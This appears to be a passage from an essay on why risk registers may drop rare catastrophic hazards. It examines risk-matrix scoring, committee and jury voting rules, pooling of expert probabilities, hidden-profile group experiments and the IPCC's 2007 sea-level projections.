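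Institutions must still assess each hazard before ranking it, and disputed hazards are among the hardest to assess because people disagree about what counts as evidence. A register therefore needs some test for entry. The test could require supporters to describe how the hazard would cause harm and what evidence would change their minds, which a minority could do without first persuading the majority.

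## The case that scoring rules do the dropping

A hazard can disappear from a register even when everyone agrees it is real. Many institutions score each hazard's likelihood and impact on short scales, multiply the two scores, and act on the highest results. If this method ranks rare catastrophes near the bottom, loosening the consensus requirement will not bring them back. Risk analysts have criticised the method for years, but mostly for misranking hazards in general rather than for dropping tail risks.

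### How a five-by-five matrix works

A team divides likelihood and impact into five bands each, numbered 1 to 5. In the UK government's guidance for project managers, the bands run from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" and from "minor" to "critical". People who know the subject choose one likelihood band and one impact band for each hazard, which places it in a cell of a five-by-five grid. They multiply the two numbers to get a rating from 1 to 25. The grid is usually coloured green for low ratings, yellow for middling ones and red for high ones. Managers deal with the highest ratings first and may set a cut-off below which a hazard leaves the list or never reaches senior staff.

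The bands in this table are invented for the example that follows.

| Score | Likelihood in one year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below £500,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | £500,000 to £5 million |
| 3 | 5–25% | £5 million to £50 million |
| 4 | 25–75% | £50 million to £500 million |
| 5 | Above 75% | Above £500 million |

Hazard A has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a £10 billion loss. It scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which are multiplied to give a rating of 5. Hazard B has a 30 per cent chance each year of causing a £10 million loss. It scores 4 and 3, so its rating is 12, and managers deal with it first. But A's expected loss (probability times size) is £50 million a year, compared with £3 million for B.

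The ranking is wrong because the scores shrink the difference in impact much more than the difference in likelihood. B is 60 times as likely as A and gets four times its likelihood score. A's loss is 1,000 times B's, but A gets less than twice B's impact score. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that band numbers are ranks. They give the order of the hazards but not the size of the differences between them, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

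It can be reasonable to rank risks by something other than expected loss. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reports estimates that people feel a loss roughly in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.8, A would still weigh about four times as much as B, but at 0.5, B would weigh about twice as much as A, so someone could deliberately put B first. An institution that could not survive losing £10 billion would lean towards A instead. Wall objects that a matrix leaves out how the decision-maker feels about each outcome, and that colours and scores chosen without that information are meaningless.

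### Caps, floors, short horizons and past data

The top impact band usually has no upper limit, so hazard A would score 5 whether it cost £600 million or £600 billion. The top band can also start very low. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, gives an example scale whose top severity level begins at one death or $10 million of damage. On that scale, A and B would score the same for severity, and B's rating would be at least twice A's.

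A cap on the impact scale can distort the ranking even when the rest of the arithmetic is sound. Suppose each band on both scales is ten times as wide as the one below it, and the team adds the scores, which is then roughly equivalent to multiplying likelihood by impact. If the top likelihood band runs from 10 to 100 per cent, B scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact, a total of 8. A scores 3 for likelihood. If the impact scale continues past 5, A scores 6 for impact and ranks first with 9. If the scale stops at 5, A also totals 8 and the two hazards tie.

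The lowest likelihood band usually covers everything below some figure, such as 1 per cent, so a yearly chance of one in 200 and a yearly chance of one in a billion both score 1. For a £10 billion hazard, the expected loss is £50 million a year at one in 200 and £10 a year at one in a billion. The band can also hide disagreement between experts. If one puts the probability at one in 200 and another at one in a million, both will write 1, and the register will not show that their estimates differ by a factor of 5,000.

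No hazard in the lowest likelihood band can score more than 5 out of 25. Any cut-off above 5 therefore removes all of them, however severe. An almost certain nuisance that costs less than £500,000 also scores 5.

The period over which a team judges likelihood can change which hazard ranks higher. Over five years, the chance that A happens at least once rises to about 2.5 per cent and the chance for B to 83 per cent, so A scores 10 and B scores 15. Over thirty years they tie at 15, and over a century A scores 20 and B 15. The British national register judges the likelihood of severe space weather over five years, and many planners look no further ahead than their next budget. Hazards that can happen only after the chosen period, such as the rapid sea-level rise that worried Hansen, get the lowest likelihood score until it is late to prepare.

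Some scales also count precedents as evidence of likelihood. Lancaster City Council's *Measures of Likelihood and Impact* (2025) gives a hazard 3 for likelihood if there is "a history of occurrence at the council or similar organisations", or if its probability is between 20 and 50 per cent. A hazard that has never happened has to qualify on probability alone, and doubters will ask where the number came from. Sometimes it can be estimated without a record of the disaster itself. Wall describes estimating the cost of earthquakes over 20 years by combining geologists' figures for their frequency and strength with engineers' figures for the damage at each strength. This works because the experts broadly accept the models, but for a contested hazard they may disagree about the model itself.

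### What Cox proved

The best-known critic of the matrix is the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox also proved a theorem about how a matrix should be coloured, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a project-management blog, sets out. It defines risk as probability multiplied by impact, with both measured from 0 to 1, and it makes three demands:

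- Every hazard in a red cell must be a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- A hazard that gets steadily likelier and more severe must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red.
- Equal risks must get the same colour as far as a grid allows, with the rule enforced strictly for red and green only.

If a matrix meets all three requirements, every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest impact column must be green, and no cell in the next row or column can be red. The lowest row cannot contain red because its probabilities run down to zero. Its cell for rare catastrophes therefore includes hazards with almost no expected loss, and coloring that cell red would rank some of them above larger risks in green cells. The other two requirements then rule out yellow in that row.

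So a matrix that is consistent in Cox's sense has to colour hazard A green, even if A is not a small risk. A shares its cell with the one-in-a-billion hazard, which has an expected loss of £10 a year, and no single colour suits both. Splitting the lowest likelihood band into several would separate the two hazards, but the new lowest band would have the same problem.

Scoring rules do not have to rank tail risks low, although simple multiplication tends to. Some matrices break Cox's rules in favour of rare catastrophes. A US military standard that Krisper reproduces rates an "improbable" catastrophe as medium and a "remote" one as high. A US Army grid in Wall's paper gives more weight to consequences than to likelihood and rates a catastrophe that will "almost never" happen as yellow.

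Cox also showed that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, because they can rank hazards less accurately than chance would. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's example of a grid with two bands on each scale. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and that each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium because it is high on one scale, but its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14.

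Here the matrix overrates the rare, severe hazard, as it does in another of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week, yet the military standard arguably gives the weekly leak the higher rating. Cox's results show that matrices misrank hazards, but not that they consistently rank tail risks too low.

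Vatanpour and colleagues tested the worry using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that blood transfusions could spread. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but every infection that the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. They found the kind of error Cox predicted only after adding four hypothetical hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. However, the matrix's low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, so HIV got the same colour as a mild virus whose calculated risk was 30 times higher. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and that it would be a mistake to abandon matrices altogether.

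### How people fill in the grid

Some of the distortion comes from how people judge probabilities rather than from multiplication. According to Wall, people treat probabilities below about 5 per cent as zero and give too much weight to those between 5 and 40 per cent. Hazard A falls in the range that people ignore, and hazard B in the range that they exaggerate. Someone who hears "0.5 per cent" may not record A at all, in which case its omission cannot be due to its rating.

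People also avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement, in which 75 per cent of the answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. A summary of a review of 30 oil-industry papers, published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists this "centering bias" among the known faults of matrices. Krisper suggests adding a more extreme level to the scale so that the old extreme no longer looks extreme. The UK government's guidance recommends uneven scales for a similar reason.

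This habit can raise a tail risk's rating. If a cautious assessor moves a rare catastrophe from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 5 to 4 for impact, its rating rises from 5 to 12. The lowest likelihood row will then be empty even though nobody has dropped any risk.

Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Risk Register* (2026), which covers the Avon Pension Fund, has an empty row of this kind. It lists 17 hazards, including cyber attack, poor investment returns and late contributions from employers. The council scores each one before and after taking its precautions into account. No hazard falls below "unlikely", which scores 2, either time, so the band worth 1 is unused. The lowest rating after precautions is 6, so a rare hazard with critical impact would score 5 and rank below everything on the list.

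The register does not show why the row is empty. The council may have removed rare hazards with low ratings, or staff may have rated them as more likely than they were. Perhaps nobody suggested any, or colleagues rejected those suggestions. A pension fund may also face few rare hazards that its other entries do not already cover.

### Telling scoring apart from disagreement

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a single hazard. Suppose ten people assess hazard A separately, and the register has a cut-off of 6. If all ten accept that A is real and score it 1 × 5, it drops off the list with nobody objecting. A better scale would help in that case, but a looser agreement rule would not. If instead four people score it 4 × 5 and want it listed, while the other six refuse to list it at all, a looser agreement rule would help but a better scale would not, because the six are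 not objecting to the number.

If scoring removes tail risks, uncontested ones should be missing from a register about as often as contested ones, whereas if agreement rules remove them, most of the missing ones should be contested. The British national register lists a national power failure, so scoring did not remove that uncontested tail risk. This may be because hazards are included for their impact and not for a combined rating, although the register's use of one reasonable worst-case scenario for each hazard can still leave out the extremes.

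The test is harder to apply when people disguise disagreement as a score. A sceptic who wants a hazard off the list can give it 1 for likelihood and say nothing more, and the final rating will look the same as if everyone had agreed. To tell the difference, an investigator would need each person's estimate from before the discussion, preferably as a probability rather than a band. Neither the Bath register nor the template in the UK government's guidance has a column for individual estimates.

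## What voting arithmetic and group experiments show

Critics and defenders of agreement rules can both accept that a stricter rule lists fewer false alarms and fewer real dangers. They disagree about which number falls faster. A simple probability model can answer that question for any committee if someone knows how often its members are right.

### Approval by one, by some or by all

The model comes from an economics paper, Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which starts from the fact that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. How often an organisation errs depends on how it combines their judgements. The paper compares two extreme designs. A hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it, while a polyarchy accepts it as soon as any one unit does. In a risk register, a real hazard corresponds to a good project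 and a spurious hazard to a bad one.

Layered registers like those NIST describes, in which managers pass selected entries up to the next level, work much like a hierarchy. If each of three levels would keep a disputed but real hazard with probability 0.4, the hazard reaches the top about 6% of the time. The design is popular partly because it saves work, since senior people never review entries their juniors have rejected.

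Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, then dealt with the cases in between. Their committee has n members and accepts a project when at least k of them approve. If each member approves independently with probability p, the chance of acceptance is

P = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j people from n. Raising k always lowers P, for good and bad projects alike. A committee of fixed size can therefore reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

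### Ten members and a hundred candidates

In an example with illustrative figures, ten members independently judge 100 proposed hazards, of which 5 are real. Each member endorses a real but contested hazard with probability 0.4 and a spurious one with probability 0.05.

| Endorsements needed | Chance of listing a real hazard | Chance of listing a spurious one | Real hazards on the list (of 5) | False entries (of 95) |
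|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% | 5.0 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 95% | 8.6% | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 83% | 1.2% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.1% | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 17% | about 0% | 0.8 | about 0 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 0% | about 0 | about 0 |

Raising the requirement from one endorsement to two removes 30 false entries and loses, on average, a fifth of a real hazard. Raising it from three to four removes about as many real hazards as false entries. Raising it from three to six removes the one remaining false entry and loses more than three real hazards. For this committee, then, a stricter requirement works very well at first but does mostly harm beyond three endorsements.

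The calculation does not include severity, so a hazard that could kill a million people has the same chance of entering the register as one that could flood a basement, if the same share of members believe in it. This supports the critics' second premise, that an agreement rule excludes disputed hazards however severe they are.

A unanimity rule often excludes undisputed hazards too. If each member independently endorses a real hazard with probability 0.95, all ten members of a group will endorse it only 60 per cent of the time, and all twenty members of a larger group only 36 per cent. Under a six-out-of-ten rule the same hazard almost always passes, so a majority rule separates accepted hazards from contested ones much more sharply than unanimity does.

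Whether to require fewer than three endorsements depends on how much more harmful a missed hazard is than a false entry. Lowering the requirement from three to two adds the hazards with exactly two supporters, on average 0.6 of a real hazard and 7.1 false ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is at least about twelve times as harmful as a false entry. Going from two to one adds 0.2 of a real hazard and 30 false ones, which is worthwhile only if the ratio is at least about 150 to one.

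Listing a catastrophic hazard does not prevent it, so a ratio of twelve is harder to reach than it sounds. Hazard A in the scoring example had an expected loss of £50 million a year. If listing it led to precautions that cut this loss by 1 per cent, the entry would be worth £500,000 a year. Accepting two endorsements would then make sense if each false entry cost less than about £43,000 a year. That is plausible if false entries only take up some staff time. They may cost more if they also damage the register's credibility, because nearly two-thirds of the entries accepted on two endorsements would be false.

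Sah and Stiglitz derive a general formula for the best k. It favours a majority rule when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and an unscreened project would on average break even. Neither condition holds here. For this committee, the best requirement is three endorsements if a miss and a false entry are equally bad, and six only if a false entry is more than 170 times as bad as a miss. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more endorsements, but that the requirement should grow by less than the committee does. If the committee doubles to twenty, the best requirement when both errors are equally bad rises from three to five.

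These results depend on members rarely endorsing spurious hazards. If each member endorses a spurious hazard with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, the best threshold becomes six endorsements when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and four when a miss is twelve times as bad. People probably tell real hazards from spurious ones least well on the subjects where they disagree most, and this is the best argument for strict rules that can be drawn from the model. Filling in the table for an actual register requires knowing how its members voted on the hazards they rejected and which of those turned out to be real.

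### When members share their mistakes

Real members do not judge independently, because they read the same reports, trained in the same departments and listen to the same respected colleague. Suppose that all ten adopt that colleague's opinion, which is as good as anyone else's, half the time and judge separately the other half. Under unanimity, the chance of listing a real contested hazard rises from almost nothing to 20 per cent, because the colleague's endorsement can now secure everyone else's. The chance of listing a spurious one rises to 2.5 per cent. The committee would list 2.4 false entries on average, more than twice as many as ten independent members would list if only three endorsements were required.

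Shared errors also affect the loose rules. If one endorsement is enough, the chance of listing a real hazard falls from 99 to 70 per cent, because half the time only one person is in effect looking for it. The choice of rule therefore matters less. Moving from three endorsements to two still adds about twelve false entries for each real one, because the cases that the colleague decides come out the same way under both rules. A committee in this position would gain more from recruiting members who think independently than from changing its threshold.

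Members may also share the reticence that Hansen described. If it halved every member's chance of endorsing any hazard, the three-endorsement rule would list a real contested hazard 32 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. Lowering the requirement to two would partly offset this effect, raising the figure to 62 per cent, with a 2.5 per cent chance of listing a spurious hazard.

### How unanimity can let false entries in

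Unanimity is the safest guard against false entries only if doubters vote according to their doubts, so that any one of them can stop an entry. In *Convicting the Innocent*, an article about juries, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed why doubters might vote otherwise.

Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts can therefore reason that their vote matters only if everyone else found the evidence convincing, which is a strong reason to convict despite the doubts. If every juror reasons this way, the votes carry little information about what each of them saw.

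Suppose a hazard is as likely to be real as spurious, and each of ten members has an independent private hint that is right 80 per cent of the time. Everyone wants to list the hazard if it is more likely real than not. If nine members endorse it because of their hints, the tenth should endorse it too, even with a discouraging hint, because the odds that it is real are still about 65,000 to one.

But the others can reason in the same way, which makes their votes weaker evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find the point at which no member would gain by voting differently. In this example, under unanimity, members with discouraging hints still endorse the hazard about 77 per cent of the time, so the committee lists a spurious hazard 13 per cent of the time and a real one 63 per cent of the time. With a six-out-of-ten rule, members can follow their hints, and those figures are 0.6 and 97 per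 cent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also prove that adding jurors drives the chance of error towards zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, but not under unanimity.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) disputes the conclusion by adding two features of real trials, mistrials and discussion among the jurors. For each feature, it identifies general conditions under which jurors do best to vote as they see the evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer wrong verdicts than any other rule.

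The part of this defence that relies on mistrials does not fit most registers. Prosecutors can retry a case after a jury splits, but when a workshop splits, the hazard stays off the list, just as if members had unanimously rejected it. An institution could imitate the jury by sending a hazard back for further study whenever members are not unanimous either way.

The part that relies on discussion is more promising, because people in risk workshops do talk. A common argument for unanimity is that it forces discussion, since nobody can outvote a holdout. But Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

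Few people in a workshop are likely to calculate when their vote will matter, but many will have had the simpler thought that the others must know something, which leads to the same vote. Some of the swine flu experts may have thought this when President Ford asked them for objections and got silence, although Neustadt and Fineberg's account doesn't establish it.

### Pooling probabilities

A vote throws away most of what each person believes. A committee can ask for probabilities instead, but it must then choose how to combine them. The choice matters most when one person disagrees sharply with the rest, for example when nine experts put the chance of a £10 billion disaster at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 20 per cent.

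| Method | Pooled probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1% | £209 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.17% | £17 million |
| Median | 0.1% | £10 million |

If the register admits hazards with a probability of at least 1 per cent, this hazard qualifies under the mean but not under the other two methods. The choice of averaging method therefore in effect determines the agreement rule.

The mean is right if exactly one of the experts understands the hazard and nobody can tell which. There is then a one in ten chance that the true figure is 20 per cent and a nine in ten chance that it is 0.1 per cent, which averages 2.1 per cent. But almost all of that average comes from one person's estimate. If the tenth expert meant 0.2 per cent and gave 20 per cent by mistake, the correct mean is 0.11 per cent.

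The median is the natural choice for someone who worries about slips, misread questions and people who exaggerate to get attention, because it isn't affected by how far away the outlier is. For the same reason, a sizeable minority can have no effect on it. If four of the ten said 20 per cent, the median would still be 0.1 per cent, which is hard to defend when the subject is a catastrophe.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten figures together and takes the tenth root. It suits cases in which experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, which may happen when each expert multiplies several uncertain steps together. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives the same result whether the experts revise their figures before or after pooling, provided all ten see the new evidence and agree on how strongly it counts.

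But the geometric mean gives confident sceptics great influence. If one of the nine lowered their estimate from 0.1 per cent to one in a billion, the pooled figure would fall from 0.17 to 0.04 per cent, while the mean would hardly move. If any expert said zero, the result would be zero whatever the others thought, so this method gives every member a veto, as unanimity does. An institution can also publish all ten figures without pooling them.

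The tenth expert may be wrong. In the committee of ten, a spurious hazard gets at least one supporter 40 per cent of the time. About 30 of the 100 candidates have exactly one endorsement, and on average 0.2 of these are real, or about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 20 before the vote. A single endorsement therefore counts against a hazard, because it comes with nine refusals. With two supporters the chance that the hazard is real is 8 per cent, and with three it is 52 per cent. An institution that took the highest estimate for every hazard would adopt its members' worst overestimates.

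This calculation assumes that all ten members are equally well informed. It fails if the lone supporter is the only one who has seen the relevant evidence.

### Evidence that only one member has

Committees can discuss a hazard before they vote, and discussion ought to help a lone member who has good evidence. Psychologists have tested this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a researcher distributes facts so that the best option looks poor to each member but looks best once the group pools them.

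*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two facts that point to guilt, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person alone would lean towards guilt by two facts to one, so they would vote to convict. If they first shared everything they knew, they would have three facts for innocence and two for guilt, and would not convict.

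*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment. Students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good and four bad, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the attributes. In others, each member read all four of A's bad attributes but only two of the eight good ones, so A looked worse than a rival, even though the four members together had all eight.

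Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. The researchers had warned everyone that other members might have facts they lacked. Discussion did not usually make up for the divided information, and in one version of the task it raised the share of members who preferred B from 61 to 75 per cent.

Stasser and Titus explain this with two tendencies. A group is more likely to hear a fact that several members know, because more people can bring it up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. When the students wrote down what they remembered, the groups with divided information recalled more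 of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, but no more of the bad ones.

Across all versions of the task, 25 groups had three members who started with the same favourite and a fourth who started with another. The fourth member's favourite never won. In many of these groups the fourth member may have been mistaken, as the arithmetic would suggest. But the seven groups with divided information that chose A all included at least two members who had preferred it from the start, so one early supporter was not enough to win a group over, even when the group's combined facts favoured that person's choice.

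Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring more facts into the open. In some of the groups with divided information, they therefore arranged the facts so that two members leaned towards B and two towards C. Of these groups, 12 per cent chose A, compared with 24 per cent of those where everyone leaned towards B, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Other experiments have tested whether an appointed devil's advocate does any better.

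Later work has repeatedly found the same pattern. A meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information, as *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend a greater share of the time on what everyone already knew, so inviting more people to a risk workshop may not bring out more of what each of them knows.

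*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which most groups chose the inferior option even though the researchers gave all members the same goals and paid them for good choices.

Better discussion might not be enough to change people's minds. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a personnel choice, then had them read the record of a discussion in which a group had exchanged every fact. Hardly anyone found the best option, although they had all the facts and faced no group pressure. The researchers' explanation is that people judge new facts in light of their existing preferences. If officials do the same, a member who gave a hazard a sceptical score last week may read a colleague's new evidence and still not change the score. Collecting private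 estimates before a meeting protects people from one another's influence, but it could also give them a position to defend.

### From student groups to risk registers

In these experiments the researcher decides which option is best. Stasser and Titus define it as the option that most of the group's combined information supports, and note that it need not be correct in any other sense. Hidden-profile tasks are also designed so that the unshared facts point towards the best option. A researcher could as easily give one member a misleading fact, and a group that ignored it would then do well. Nobody knows how many disputed hazards resemble each kind of task, so the experiments show that groups can waste what one member knows, but not how often this makes a risk register worse.

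The type of question matters too. Jarrett (2009), summarising a different meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, reports that groups spent most of their time on information they already shared, but did better on problems with a correct answer than when they were seeking a consensus judgement. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests this may be because groups overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe that someone can demonstrate the answer. Groups assessing a contested tail risk have no such assurance, so the laboratory results are probably more relevant to hazards such as an escape of advanced AI from human control than to whether a bridge can carry a given load.

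Other differences favour registers. The students had to choose one candidate, whereas a register can add a hazard without removing another. Officials can circulate a draft, look things up and come back the following month, and they often know which colleague is the expert on what.

The experiments also provide little evidence about agreement rules, because they varied who knew what and not how many people had to agree. Patt's climate reports come closer to testing such rules, but the sample is small. No student in the experiments had to judge a one-in-a-thousand chance. The researchers also supplied the facts about the candidates, so nobody had reason to suspect that a colleague had invented or misunderstood one.

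People who compile registers also meet repeatedly. Over the years they learn whose evidence is good, which should help a specialist with an unpopular worry get a hearing, but they also remember who raised the last false alarm and may be less willing to listen to that person.

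## Whether the IPCC's reports lean towards understatement

The IPCC has published forecasts since 1990, so researchers can now check some of them for the tendency to understate that the critics' argument depends on. Weak models or missing studies could produce the same tendency, so it also helps to look at how the panel's scientists arrived at their most disputed forecast, on West Antarctic ice in the 2007 report.

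### How the panel reaches agreement

The IPCC assesses existing research and does none of its own. Governments agree an outline for each report and nominate experts, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses the author teams. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change and Working Group III ways of limiting it. Each chapter team assesses studies that appeared before a cut-off date, and outside experts and governments comment on its drafts.

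Chapter teams look for wording that their members can accept, normally without voting. According to *Scientific consensus-seeking*, some observers see the result as the lowest common denominator of scientific opinion, while others see it as a description of the whole range, including disputes. Guidance for the sixth assessment, which the panel completed in 2023, asked teams to seek the "full range of views" but did not explain how. The agreed text has left out some opinions since the first report in 1990. In the foreword to that report, the co-chair John Houghton acknowledged a minority of opinions that the authors had not managed to accommodate.

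IPCC authors use fixed terms for probability. In *Draft Summary for Policymakers*, the version of the 2007 summary sent to governments for approval, Alley, Berntsen and colleagues (2006) used "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent, "very likely" for one above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 per cent. A "likely" range can therefore leave out outcomes with a combined probability of up to a third, including the most severe.

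Since 2010 the panel has instructed authors to grade their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree about it. A disputed hazard therefore gets a low confidence grade, however severe it would be. "Low confidence" means that the authors cannot judge the matter well, but a hurried reader may think it means the event is unlikely.

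Government delegates and lead authors spend several days on the line-by-line approval of the summary. One delegation can hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating their sentences. Delegations can record a formal dissent from a summary but rarely do.

### West Antarctica in the 2007 report

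According to Brysse and colleagues, sea level could rise three to six metres if the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated rapidly, over a few centuries to a few millennia. Ice sheets lose ice when their surfaces melt and when their glaciers slide into the sea. The models of the time handled melting fairly well but could not reproduce sudden changes in how fast glaciers slid. In early 2002 most of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. *Antarctica and the IPCC*, a 2007 comment, pointed out that no existing model could simulate such events.

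These observations upset an earlier agreement. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to trace what happened. The details below come from long extracts of that study reproduced in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), by the climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the panel. The IPCC's 2001 authors had considered the ice sheet stable until 2100 and had given a highly uncertain figure for its fastest possible loss after that. By the time the next team was writing, glaciologists no longer trusted the models behind those judgements.

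According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2007 authors had at least four options:

- They could use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their faults. They decided against it, because the unreliable part was the very thing in dispute, the flow of ice.
- They could estimate the rise by several simpler methods and publish all the results, with comments on how credible each was. They considered this, but the studies were only just emerging and had not yet passed peer review.
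- They could present their figures as a probable lower bound. They considered this too.
- They could add up what they could calculate reasonably well, which was the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, and assume that ice flow would stay at about its recent rate. They chose this.

The projected sea-level rise was 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across six emissions scenarios. The assumption about ice flow contributed very little to it. The full chapter on projections in IPCC (2007) estimated that the recent acceleration would add about 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. It also estimated that the total would fall by 2 centimetres if the acceleration instead died away over about a century, and that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in step with global temperature. The chapter stated that the likelihood of any of these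 cases could not be assessed.

The chapter openly acknowledged that the known causes of sea-level rise did not add up to the rise measured between 1961 and 2003, and warned that this "may imply an underestimate in projections". Elsewhere in the volume, the IPCC reported "no consensus about what dynamical changes could occur in the Antarctic Ice Sheet". The summary included similar wording.

### The draft and the approved text

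Critics most expect softening during line-by-line approval. This can be checked directly by comparing the October 2006 draft of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* with the text approved in Paris, where delegates met from 29 January to 1 February 2007.

| Point | Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by the 2090s with the highest emissions | 0.43 m (range 0.28–0.58 m) | 0.26–0.59 m, with no central figure |
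| Heading or note on ice flow | Ranges leave out uncertainty about ice flow | Column heading excludes "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" |
| Effect if ice flow grew with temperature | Adds 10–25% of the central estimate | Adds 0.1–0.2 m to the top of the range |
| Larger rises | No mention | "Larger values cannot be excluded", and no upper bound is possible |
| Comparison with the 2001 report | Projections are smaller | Middle of each range is within 10% of the 2001 average |
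| Size of the ice-flow effects | No consensus | No consensus |

The warnings about ice became stronger between the draft and the approved text. In the highest scenario, the draft allowed at most 0.11 metres for faster ice flow. The approved text allowed up to 0.2 metres and added that the true figure could be larger. It also dropped the central estimates, which had made the numbers look more certain than they were, and the sentence saying that the projections had shrunk. Neither document shows who asked for which change, and the scientists may have made some of them before the meeting. But government negotiation did not weaken this part of the summary, and the scientists themselves wrote the words "no consensus".

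Even so, a reader who wanted one figure for a sea wall could find 0.59 metres in the table, but had no figure for ice flow.

### What the authors said about their choice

Several of the 2007 authors, including Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, told the interviewers that the decision was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. They were defending their own work, and all three had also signed the 2008 reply to Oppenheimer by Solomon and colleagues. Brysse and colleagues accept that the 2007 authors may have been right, but find it equally plausible that they were too cautious. One of the critics Brysse and colleagues cite, Jonathan Overpeck, was a drafting author of the summary.

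O'Reilly and colleagues asked the people involved about consensus, and none of them mentioned any pressure to reach one. This carries extra weight because two of the study's co-authors, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, have blamed the pursuit of consensus for understatement. The researchers concluded that the IPCC authors had perhaps been right not to force an agreement that did not exist. They attribute the lack of agreement mainly to new data, and say that new writing teams and a new division of chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle.

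They also found that other IPCC authors had handled disagreement differently. For climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, authors gave the full range of plausible values with probabilities. Working Group II, assessing the same ice sheets as Working Group I, gave a range of possible long-term sea-level rises and stated its confidence in them. Its chapter in the IPCC (2007) report treated the loss of the ice sheets as a "key vulnerability" because of its size and irreversibility. So the panel's rules did not require authors to leave out a number they disagreed about. Curry thought the real fault was overconfidence in 2001, followed by a failure to explain why the numbers had been removed. Curry would have preferred to see every plausible scenario, including those based on rough calculations, with a rough judgement of how likely each was.

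### Forecasts against measurements

The West Antarctic case concerns one forecast, but critics claim that the IPCC tends to understate in general. Brysse and colleagues collected several comparisons between forecasts and events, including one by Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist who has often criticised the panel. The 1995 row in the table below comes from Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which reports a later check by Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf.

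| Report | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Temperature and sea level | Both rose less than the central forecast |
| 1995 | Sea level up by almost 8 cm in 30 years | About 9 cm |
| 2001 | Sea level up by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year in 1993–2006 |
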